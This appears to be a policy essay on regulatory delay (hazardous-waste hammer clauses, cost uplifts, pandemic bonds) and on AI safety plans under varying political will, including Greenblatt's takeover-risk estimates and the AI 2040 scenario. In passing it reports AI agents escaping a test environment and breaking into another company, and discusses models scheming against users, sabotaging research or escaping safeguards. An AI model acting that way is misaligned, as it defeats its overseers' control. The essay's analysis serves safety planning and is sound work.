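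The threat of American regulation could help here. NRDC says that the Reagan administration wanted a treaty partly because US companies would otherwise be the only ones barred from using CFCs. A strict federal law on advanced models would give American developers a similar reason to want the same limits in China, though they could also lobby against the law.

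## Rules written on the assumption that someone will be late

When Europe's standards bodies fell behind, the EU postponed the duties that depended on their work. Companies lost nothing by the delay and gained at least a year to prepare. Other lawmakers and planners have expected delay from the start and tried, with mixed results, to write rules that would still work.

### A ban that starts if the regulator is late

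A hammer clause is a provision in a law that imposes a strict default if the regulator misses its deadline. The best-known example comes from American hazardous-waste law.

In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for handling hazardous waste. *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill 1991), a guide to the law by an EPA lawyer, says that the Carter administration gave the programme little money and the EPA missed the deadline. After a lawsuit, the agency issued the rules in three parts under court order, the last in July 1982, about four years late. Judges struggled to speed the agency up. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), a federal court complained that the EPA had missed each deadline so far and now wanted two more years "on the most shallow showing".

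Congress responded with *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which restricted the burial of untreated hazardous waste in stages. The EPA had to set treatment standards for each group of wastes by a fixed date, and companies could still bury waste that met them. If the EPA set no standard, a default ban on burial applied even to waste that companies had already treated well.

The dates below come from EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990), the last rule in the series.

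| Wastes | Deadline | Default if there was no standard | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | 7 November 1986 |
| Certain liquids and chlorine-type compounds | 8 July 1987 | Ban | 8 July 1987 |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | "Soft hammer" | 8 August 1988 |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | "Soft hammer" | 8 June 1989 |
| Everything left | 8 May 1990 | "Hard hammer" | 8 May 1990 |

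Under the soft hammer, a company could still use a landfill or waste pond, but only one that met strict new design rules, such as having two liners. The company also had to certify that it had looked for a way to treat the waste and found no practical alternative. The hard hammer banned land disposal altogether.

Congress allowed some exceptions to the ban. A company could bury untreated waste if it showed that nothing harmful would leak out while the waste was still dangerous. If the country lacked treatment plants for some waste, the EPA could delay the ban for that waste by up to two years. A company that had signed a contract for treatment capacity could get one more year, renewable once. During these delays, any landfill or pond that took the waste still had to meet the new design rules.

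### How the EPA did with and without a hammer

The EPA issued all five rules by their deadlines, four of them on the last day. Hill credits the hammers, saying the agency wanted to avoid the economic disruption of leaving companies with no legal way to dispose of their waste.

"On time" needs some qualification. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) set standards for only some of the wastes in that group and left the rest to the soft hammer. The EPA did the same in 1989, then set standards for many of the remaining wastes in its last rule. For some of the liquids in the 1987 group, such as those containing cyanide, it set no standard and let the ban stand. In 1990 it gave companies three more months to comply with the final rule, or up to two years where there weren't enough treatment plants. By the definitions used here, several of these deliveries were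 weakened, but the default still gave the public some protection where the EPA hadn't finished.

Congress also set many deadlines without hammers in 1984, which allows a rough comparison. According to GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), the law contained 76 deadlines, eight of them with hammers. By April 1988, the EPA had completed three of the four hammer deadlines that had come due. It had completed 24 of the others and missed 37, a completion rate of about 39%. Four deadlines are too few to prove much, and Congress presumably put hammers on the tasks it cared about most, which the EPA might have done first anyway.

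A closer comparison comes from wastes that the EPA classified as hazardous after 1984, because the same agency was writing the same kind of rule under the same law. Congress gave it six months to set treatment standards for each of these wastes but attached no automatic ban. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* reports that the agency missed these deadlines and that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. The EPA then agreed to a schedule in court and issued the rules in four phases between 1991 and 1998. The automatic ban can't explain all of the difference, since the EPA had two to five and a half years to set standards for the other wastes, but a delay of years is hard to explain by a tight deadline alone.

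### What the hammers cost

Congress deliberately made the default rules harsh. Porter (1986), who ran the EPA's waste programme, described them as typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

The main criticism is that an agency will neglect work that has no hammer attached. GAO found that about 2,500 waste facilities might need to clean up existing contamination, that the work could last until 2025, and that the EPA had put statutory deadlines ahead of it. Meanwhile, the contamination could be getting worse. GAO thought the EPA would do better to set measurable goals and a long-term strategy. That would have given the EPA more freedom to choose its priorities, but Congress had written the hammers because it no longer trusted the agency to do so.

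A rushed agency may also write bad rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 guide for legislators, judges hammers fairly effective at speeding agencies up, but cites a case study in which they led to neglected duties, decisions by junior staff and arguably too little time to settle scientific questions. The EPA, for example, had to revise the standards in its 1990 waste rule after a court found that they failed to deal with other harmful substances that some wastes might contain.

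Strict defaults can also apply to cases they weren't meant for. The rules didn't require anyone to dig up old waste, but any waste a company dug up had to meet the new standards, so a company might reasonably decide to leave it in the ground. In 1997 GAO reported that the restrictions could harm cleanups.

### Why an industry might want the rule

*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) argues that hammers now also matter because companies often block American rules in court. Without a hammer's default rule, an industry that gets a rule struck down goes back to having no rule. If a strict default would take effect instead, winning the case could leave the industry worse off.

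Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress wrote strict mortgage-lending standards into the law, to take effect automatically if a new consumer agency didn't issue its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied detailed data, won some changes for small loans and didn't sue. Years later, they asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules. By contrast, Congress told the Federal Reserve only that the fees shops pay on debit-card purchases must be "reasonable and proportional" to costs. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents, settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, and was still defending the rule in court in 2026.

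The debit-card example fits the theory less well than Lipton suggests. Merchants brought the first lawsuit because they wanted a lower cap, so a strict default would have given them more reason to sue. Lipton's better point is that the Fed may have raised the cap because it feared a lawsuit from the banks. The mortgage example is stronger, though lenders were in a poor position to resist because they had just helped cause a financial crisis.

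Lipton recommends hammers for AI legislation too. Congress seldom uses them, probably because it must first agree on the strict rule that will take effect if an agency misses its deadline.

### Adding the expected delay to the estimate

A government can also plan for lateness by correcting its forecasts. In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to add an "uplift" to the cost and duration of their projects to offset the planning fallacy. Consultants had based the uplifts on 50 large public projects. For an unusual civil engineering project, the uplift on cost ranged from 6% to 66%. Planners were supposed to start at the top of the range and reduce the uplift only as they showed they had dealt with known causes of overruns, such as an unclear design.

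Reference class forecasting is a more exact version of the same idea:

1. Choose a set of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. For each, work out how far the final cost exceeded the estimate, and rank the results.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and read off the uplift that would have covered that share of past projects.

Edinburgh's second planned tram line was one of the first official uses of forecasting based on past projects' overruns. In 2004 the city's transport company put the line's basic cost at £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup checked this against past rail projects, half of which had gone over budget by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. The city therefore needed £357 million (255 × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million (255 × 1.57) for an 80%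 chance.

The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a reported cost of £776 million. That is roughly £630 million in 2004 prices, almost double the promoter's estimate and more than 50% above the corrected one. A public inquiry later put the cost higher, at about £836 million. The comparison with the estimates is approximate because the city combined parts of two planned lines and then cut the route short. The finished route was close to the second line, without its last stretch beyond the airport.

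The correction raised the estimate, but not nearly enough. One bad result doesn't refute a method that allows for one project in five to exceed its budget. Still, the tram's overrun was close to 150%, and only a tenth of the past projects had overrun by more than 68%. The city fell into a long dispute with its contractors, which no uplift could have prevented. A forecast based on past projects helps a government decide whether to build and how much to set aside, but it doesn't replace managing the work.

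Later evidence on the method is moderately encouraging. The project researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested it on 24 real projects, mostly in construction, and found that it predicted cost and duration better than the usual alternatives. It worked best when the past projects closely resembled the new one. But ten years after the Treasury introduced its uplifts, Britain's National Audit Office described over-optimism as a persistent problem in government projects. Departments can argue for a smaller uplift, and the people who do so usually want the project approved.

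Comparing overruns before and after such corrections can also easily exaggerate their benefit. A £150 million project is 50% over a budget of £100 million but only 7% over one of £140 million, even though it costs the same. For an AI safety plan, the same correction would mean assuming that an audit due in March will arrive in September and finding some protection for the six months in between.

### The pandemic bonds

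After aid arrived slowly during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the World Bank tried to remove human delay by creating a fund in 2017 that would pay poor countries automatically once an outbreak grew large enough. Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and the Bank arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. The investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions.

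For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries the fund covered.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Cases in those countries were still growing fast enough, by a set formula.

The next Ebola outbreak, which began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds paid nothing because hardly any of the deaths were in a second country, although a separate cash reserve provided some money.

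For COVID-19, the 12-week waiting period ended in late March 2020. In early April the firm that did the calculations found that cases in the covered countries weren't growing quite fast enough for a payout. On 17 April it confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition. By then, 11 weeks had passed since WHO declared an emergency, and the world had more than two million known cases. The fund paid out about $196 million to 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. The Bank dropped its plan for a second round of bonds.

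Nobody broke the rules or obstructed the payment. Investors wanted each condition as protection against paying for small outbreaks or disputed figures, but together the conditions meant that money intended for an early response could arrive only once a pandemic was well under way. CEPI, whose staff could use their judgment, was funding vaccines about 12 weeks before the bonds' conditions were met.

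### Choices for anyone writing such a rule

| | Hazardous-waste hammer | Treasury uplifts | Pandemic bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of delay | Companies with waste to dispose of | The funder, who sets money aside | Countries waiting for help |
| What happens by default | Restrictions or a ban | A larger budget | No payment |
| Who can waive the rule | The EPA for a limited time, or Congress | Officials, if they accept the planners' case | Nobody, even in an obvious emergency |
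| How observable the trigger is | Very: a date and a published rule | No trigger | Slow: counts of deaths and cases |

The burden of delay should fall on someone who can end it. Chemical companies couldn't write the EPA's rules, but they could supply data and press the agency and the White House to finish them. A poor country waiting for the bonds to pay had no such influence.

The default matters most when everyone is busy or in dispute. When standards were late, the EU postponed duties, whereas the 1984 law imposed stricter ones.

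Regulators need some power to waive a rule, because the treatment plants needed to comply with it may not have been built. The 1984 law limited each extension and kept partial protections in place during it. In 2015, Congress similarly gave railroads more time to install automatic brakes, but trains without the brakes kept running in the meantime.

A trigger should be easy to observe early. Anyone can check whether an agency has published a rule by 8 May. Counting deaths takes time, and deciding whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold is even harder, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

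### An illustration: a hammer for AI testing

The following clause is invented, to show how these choices might fit together. Suppose Congress gives a regulator 18 months to publish a standard for testing the safeguards that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. The law could say:

1. If the regulator has published no draft after 12 months, a developer may release a more capable frontier model only after outsiders chosen by the regulator have tested it for 20 business days and published their results.
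2. If there is no final standard after 18 months, no developer may release a model trained with more computing power than the largest one already on sale.
3. Both restrictions end when the standard takes effect, and developers follow the standard instead.
4. The regulator may postpone step 2 once, for six months, if there are too few qualified testers. Step 1 applies in the meantime.

Developers would then want the standard to arrive on time, and a date would trigger the hammer clause. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of finishing on time, and that if it is late, there is a 30% chance that Congress suspends the clause. The public would have a 50% chance of being protected on the due date under an ordinary deadline and an 85% chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) under the hammer clause, even if the clause doesn't make the regulator any faster.

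That figure counts any published standard as a success, even an almost empty one. The easiest evasion would be for a regulator under pressure to publish such a standard on the last day, and the developers would gladly help write it. To prevent this, the law would need to set minimum requirements, such as how long testers get and what they may see, and let outsiders challenge a standard that falls short. A developer could also call a new model an update, get more ability out of the same computing power, or keep its best model for internal use, which a rule about releases doesn't cover. Internal use poses limited biological risk, but the clause wouldn't protect against a model that sabotages its developer's research.

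Repeal is the larger danger. The railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals, and Congress postponed the deadline. AI developers could warn just as credibly that China would overtake the United States while they waited to release their models. A president who opposes regulation might even want the regulator to be late, so that the ban would look absurd and Congress would repeal it.

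The hazardous-waste hammers also had an advantage that an AI clause might lack, because the EPA could base its standards on treatments that already worked, such as incineration. Testers already know how to attack a model's safeguards against misuse, so a standard for testing those safeguards is realistic. But a hammer could force a regulator to publish a standard on hidden goals by a certain date without ensuring that anyone had found a reliable test for them.

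A default milder than a ban might survive longer. In a 1990 food labeling law, Congress made the regulator's proposed rules binding if it didn't finish the final ones within 24 months. An AI law could do the same with a draft testing standard. Developers would have less reason to demand repeal, because they would face an imperfect rule rather than a ban, and the regulator would have good reason to write the draft carefully.

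## Strategies for different levels of political will

A hammer clause works only if a legislature is willing to pass it and keep it unchanged. Most of the actions that safety plans require from governments and companies also depend on political will, so anyone writing a plan has to decide how much to assume. Some researchers plan for very little help, while others describe what governments should do and try to persuade them to do it.

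### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt (2025), sorts scenarios by how much effort the world puts into reducing that risk, and adds a Plan E for almost no effort.

| Plan | Who has to act | What they deliver | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments together | Strong cooperation and a slow, controlled build-up of AI | About 10 years |
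| B | The US government | A secure lead, used for safety | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead, used for safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | What it can manage with limited computing power | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | None |

The fallback in the 2024 plan was a Plan C. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a small piece of one.

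Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Moving from E to D therefore cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, while the three steps from D to A cut it by 38 in total, an average of about 13 each. On these figures, the most valuable step could well be the first, from nobody trying to a handful of people trying.

The overall risk depends on how likely each level of effort is. If the world were equally likely to end up in D or E, the average risk would be 60%. Raising every E world to D would lower it to 45%. If one in ten of those D worlds then became an A, the average would fall by another 3.8 percentage points.

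These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, which is a good reason to take his views on capabilities seriously but weaker evidence for his takeover estimates. By July 2026 he had raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19%, so the reduction in risk from moving from Plan D to Plan A had shrunk from 38 percentage points to 26.

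The gap in risk between two plans also can't be attributed to political will alone, because governments are more likely to cooperate if the evidence of danger is clear, and clear evidence would help researchers too. A campaign that got the same agreement without that evidence might reduce the risk less.

Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. That approach relies heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

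### Plans that expect little help

At the start of 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing group Apollo Research, imagined an AI company that would follow any safety plan he gave it, as long as the plan caused no more than three months' delay. His paper *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes that an AI might be able to replace a top researcher by 2027, that there will be no major new treaty or law by then, and that nobody will stop racing. Its two minimum goals are that thieves cannot get the model's weights and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming against the people using it.

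That sounds like a technical plan, but it still needs several deliveries:

- The US government and military give the leading project real protection against spies and attackers.
- The company starts on security work years before it seems urgent.
- Its leaders use their first AI researchers mainly for safety, during a race.
- They agree beforehand on what evidence would make them stop, and go looking for it.

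Hobbhahn's security goal alone is demanding. He wants protection that would stop most state-backed thieves, a standard Anthropic no longer promises to meet on its own. He thinks the safety culture he would like exists only in militaries, if anywhere, and that AI companies probably can't build it in the time available. He also points out that a company unwilling to wait more than three months may refuse other sacrifices as well.

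A commenter objected that the plan leaves out everything that might make the US government more likely to act, such as demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials and preparation for emergencies. The commenter thought Washington was too unpredictable to rule out government action, citing the laws passed after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2026, the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn three days after their launch, which suggests that the commenter was right.

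Company plans can be fragile too, even when they don't require a treaty. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's April 2025 plan and argues that the plan fails if any one of them isn't met. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be only 43%.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, expects less of companies than Hobbhahn does. Safety researchers often hope that a developer will produce a safety case, a structured argument that its AI is safe enough to use. To meet what Shlegeris considers a high standard, the case would have to show that the developer's AIs have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AIs try hard to get around the safeguards. He thinks developers probably won't hold themselves to this standard because competition will make it too expensive.

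Later events support him. OpenAI's agents did escape from a test environment, and Anthropic's case on misalignment didn't satisfy METR. No company could yet show that the risk is below 1%, because the error rate of audits is unknown.

So Shlegeris plans for a much worse situation. *Ten people on the inside* describes a company that talks about AI risk now and then, but where only about ten employees take misalignment seriously. They are free to try things, as people often are in start-ups, but they have little influence. The company will undo their measures if they use more than perhaps 3% of its computing power or make anyone else's work harder. Within those limits, they can collect evidence of danger, install safeguards and do some alignment research. Sympathetic researchers elsewhere can help by developing methods that need few enough resources for the ten to adopt.

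This plan requires about as little of a company as any plan could, but commenters still thought it required too much. One doubted that any useful measure could avoid making someone's work harder, but later accepted that the team could check the company's internal use of AI after the fact. The same commenter guessed that ten ordinary safety researchers would get 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure of 3%. Another compared the 3% with the computing power that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, and suspected that 3% was more than the team had ever received. A company might also keep the ten researchers away from its riskiest projects, or decide that people like them cause trouble and stop hiring them.

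Shlegeris replied that some of the ten employees would need unusual political skill. He is probably right, which means that even this plan relies on an institution, because the company has to keep employing them, give them computing power and let them see what it is doing.

### Recommending what ought to happen

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project took the opposite approach with *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation. The group is known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies automate AI research and people lose control. *AI 2040* starts from a world on course for superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) in 2030. The US and China then make a deal that delays it until 2040.

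Greenblatt and his five co-authors reuse his letter labels for plans, with slightly different meanings. In their version, Plan B means holding China back, by force or sabotage if necessary, and there is a Plan S for shutting down AI development.

Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and track down existing chips. By the scenario's estimate, they could find 98.5% of these. The new chips and the ones they find would go into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would keep improving their models under a limit that both countries raise together, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Those AIs would spend the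 following years working on alignment.

Under the plan, companies would also publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group behind the plan, told Lawfare that this would let outsiders check the work and help other companies and countries catch up, so that no single one gained too much power. The new data centres would have switches that let either the US or Chinese government destroy them if the deal collapsed. As a cruder alternative, the US could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

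The plan does not extend the wait past 2040, for three reasons. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The hidden 1.5% of chips might be enough to build something dangerous in a little over ten years. Ordinary computers also keep improving, so inspectors would eventually have too many places to watch.

The technology for checking compliance looks affordable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give an initial cost of a few billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. But such estimates can depend on strong political will. The timetables in a separate study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assume political will like that in the US after the attacks of September 2001. The study describes its assumptions as very optimistic and reports low confidence in most of its estimates.

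Time would be short even with that much will. In the scenario, a US president chooses the plan in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Governments took four years just to adopt the pandemic agreement. Plan A has the advantage of needing only two governments at first. Kokotajlo compares it to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other still coordinated constantly, rather than to a conventional treaty, where the diplomats' work ends once they sign.

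### Why recommend something unlikely

The plan's proposers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the world followed the plan. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen. An adviser who recommends only what the client wants to hear isn't much use, and the client can't choose a better option without hearing about it.

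Another, more practical defence is to work through a plan year by year. Kokotajlo believes that most ambitious plans for AI fail this test, and he wants other people to apply it to their own. He mentions a war game Japan held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans ambushed and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming, and then lost the battle in much the same way.

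Astral Codex Ten adds that governments make their biggest changes in a crisis and tend to use whatever plan is ready. Events in 2026 fit this, since governments had new cryptography standards ready when they needed them but had to improvise the export order against Anthropic.

### What critics say about Plan A

The most common objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so a delay isn't justified. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects dozens of responses, disagrees but considers the conclusion reasonable for anyone who believes the premise. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks the real dispute is over whether superintelligence is coming soon. Buterin would oppose the plan if AI were an ordinary technology and lean towards supporting it if superintelligence were due in 2030, but doesn't know which is true.

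Buterin suggests that the two sides agree now on what evidence would settle their dispute. If unemployment passed 25%, for example, sceptics would become much more open to a slowdown. This is a political if-then commitment, with the same weakness as the ones companies have made. Mowshowitz asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already passed many supposed red lines without stopping. An unemployment rate is easier to observe than a dangerous capability, but the 25% threshold might be reached too late to be useful.

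Others doubt that the two governments would agree. One critic thinks China might accept equality with the US but never a deal that locked in American superiority, and Americans may insist on staying ahead. Another couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Mowshowitz replies that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed them. That is true, but failed negotiations are easier to forget, so the signed treaties may make such concessions seem more likely than they are.

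The writer Ramez Naam objects to what the plan would do if it worked. He accepts that it is meant to prevent tyranny, but calls its controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism" and says they violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy. To limit this danger, the plan would have inspectors monitor the training of new models but not people's conversations with chatbots. It also calls for publishing the research, which would make it harder for a government to favour some companies or misuse their AIs in secret. Still, two governments with joint control of the world's advanced chips would have a great deal of power, and Naam is right to worry about what they might do with it later.

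Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, thinks Plan A doesn't go far enough. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and would rather shut down AI development. But Soares doesn't consider Plan A hopeless, because trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Kokotajlo said in the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement that a shutdown might be better than Plan A. The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they don't expect a shutdown to last.

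Hobbhahn, who had already written a plan for the opposite situation, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was the best plan available. These two views are compatible, because the best available plan can still be very likely to fail.

### Whether planning for low will helps to cause it

If safety researchers plan for governments and companies that won't help, they may make that outcome more likely. Officials who hear only modest requests may conclude that the danger is modest. About ten organisations once sent a joint submission on AI to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would ignore the rest of the submission. Most of the organisations privately took catastrophic risks seriously, but readers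 could not have learned that from the submission.

Planners can also get used to terrible odds. One researcher who had given a talk about a plan with a 10–20% chance of AI takeover later admitted that they had lost sight of how awful that was.

The effect is probably strongest among the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their commitments with less careful competitors in mind. Each company's low expectations give the others a reason to lower theirs.

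There is much less evidence that pessimistic plans have affected governments. Shlegeris and Hobbhahn wrote for other researchers on an internet forum, and few legislators will have read them. Political will rose in 2026 anyway, and the most obvious cause was a series of frightening incidents. That summer, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking that governments be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition. After the escape at OpenAI, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%.

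Ambitious plans can backfire in a similar way. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, thinks its constant talk of a race with China reinforces the belief in a race, which makes cooperation difficult. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo may be right. Plan A uses this framing because officials in Washington already think that way, so it also adapts to low expectations.

The opposite worry is that planning for high political will leaves nothing usable if it never comes. Parts of Plan A would be worthless without a deal. For example, nobody will build American data centres in Mongolia as a precaution. But devices that verify what a data centre is doing could help enforce a domestic law, and more open research would help outside reviewers whether or not China took part. Greenblatt says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan is fairly robust to partial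 or poor implementation. The Plan A team has also drafted a rough guide, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for a responsible company in a Plan C world.

The scenario's main omission was domestic regulation. Nothing important happens in it until the deal with China, and Kokotajlo now regrets this. He thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Starting with domestic regulation would be easier, would do some good by itself, and would slow China too, because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress.

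Preparing for Plan A takes more than publishing a scenario online. In 2020, existing vaccine research and CEPI's available funding helped much more than reports on pandemic preparedness. The equivalents for Plan A would be working verification devices and officials on both sides who know each other.

### How much success depends on will

In *Success without dignity* and related essays, Holden Karnofsky argues that people have a decent chance of avoiding an AI takeover without much coordinated effort, even if the safety field stops growing in size and influence. He prefers the word "playbook", meaning a set of actions that each improve the odds, because "plan" suggests that everyone fails unless several unusual things happen. If he is right, the ten people on the inside could make a real difference, and a failed treaty would be a disappointment but would not make disaster inevitable.

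Some advocates argue instead that political will is itself the bottleneck. They say that companies already know many useful safeguards and don't use them. Shlegeris similarly thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will carry out. On this view, helping a legislator understand the danger is more useful than writing another research paper that proposes one more measure, because the legislator might get the known ones adopted. By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. By one estimate, American organisations working on AI policy had 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

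Greenblatt's figures are consistent with both views. With a 45% risk under Plan D, the world is more likely than not to get through with little help. But if Plan A lowers the risk to 19%, political will could remove more than half of it. The value of trying to build political will therefore depends on how much of it a given effort can produce.

### Dividing a small budget

Suppose a donor has $10 million. It can pay for safeguards that a small team inside a company could install without any new law or agreement, for a campaign to make something like Plan A more likely, or for half of each. Greenblatt's 45% and 19% serve as the risks without and with a deal. All the other numbers are invented:

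- The deal has a 10% chance of arriving in time without the campaign.
- The first $5 million of safeguards lowers the risk without a deal from 45% to 44.2%. The next $5 million lowers it only to 44%, because the donor pays for the best ones first.
- The safeguards make no difference if the deal arrives.
- The campaign raises the chance of a deal in proportion to what the donor spends on it.

With no spending, the overall risk is 42.4%. The best choice depends on how many percentage points a full $10 million campaign would add to the chance of a deal.

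| Effect of a $10 million campaign | All on safeguards | Half each | All on the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | **41.5%** | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| 3 points | 41.5% | **41.3%** | 41.6% |
| 6 points | 41.5% | 40.9% | **40.8%** |

Below about 1.4 points, the donor should put all the money into safeguards. Between about 1.4 and 5.4 points, it is best to split the money between safeguards and the campaign. Above about 5.4 points, the donor should put it all into the campaign.

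For comparison, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A by three points after AI agents escaped from OpenAI and broke into another company. The campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A by nearly twice that much to justify the whole budget, and by about half that much to justify half of it. Few campaigns with $10 million can expect to match the effect of a worldwide news story, but one that reaches the right officials just after such an incident could conceivably have half the effect.

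If half of the deals the campaign wins arrive too late to help, the campaign has to be twice as effective, and the thresholds rise to about 3 and 11 points. Deals weakened so that they do half as much good would raise the thresholds by roughly the same amount. Using Greenblatt's original 7% for Plan A lowers them to about 1 and 3.7 points.

The example also treats the two kinds of spending as separate, but they often overlap. One job Shlegeris gives the ten people on the inside is to collect evidence of danger. If their monitoring catches a model misbehaving and the company publishes the result, the same money has paid for both a safeguard and an argument for a law. The donor should look for projects like that first, and ask whether the company will let the team publish what it finds.
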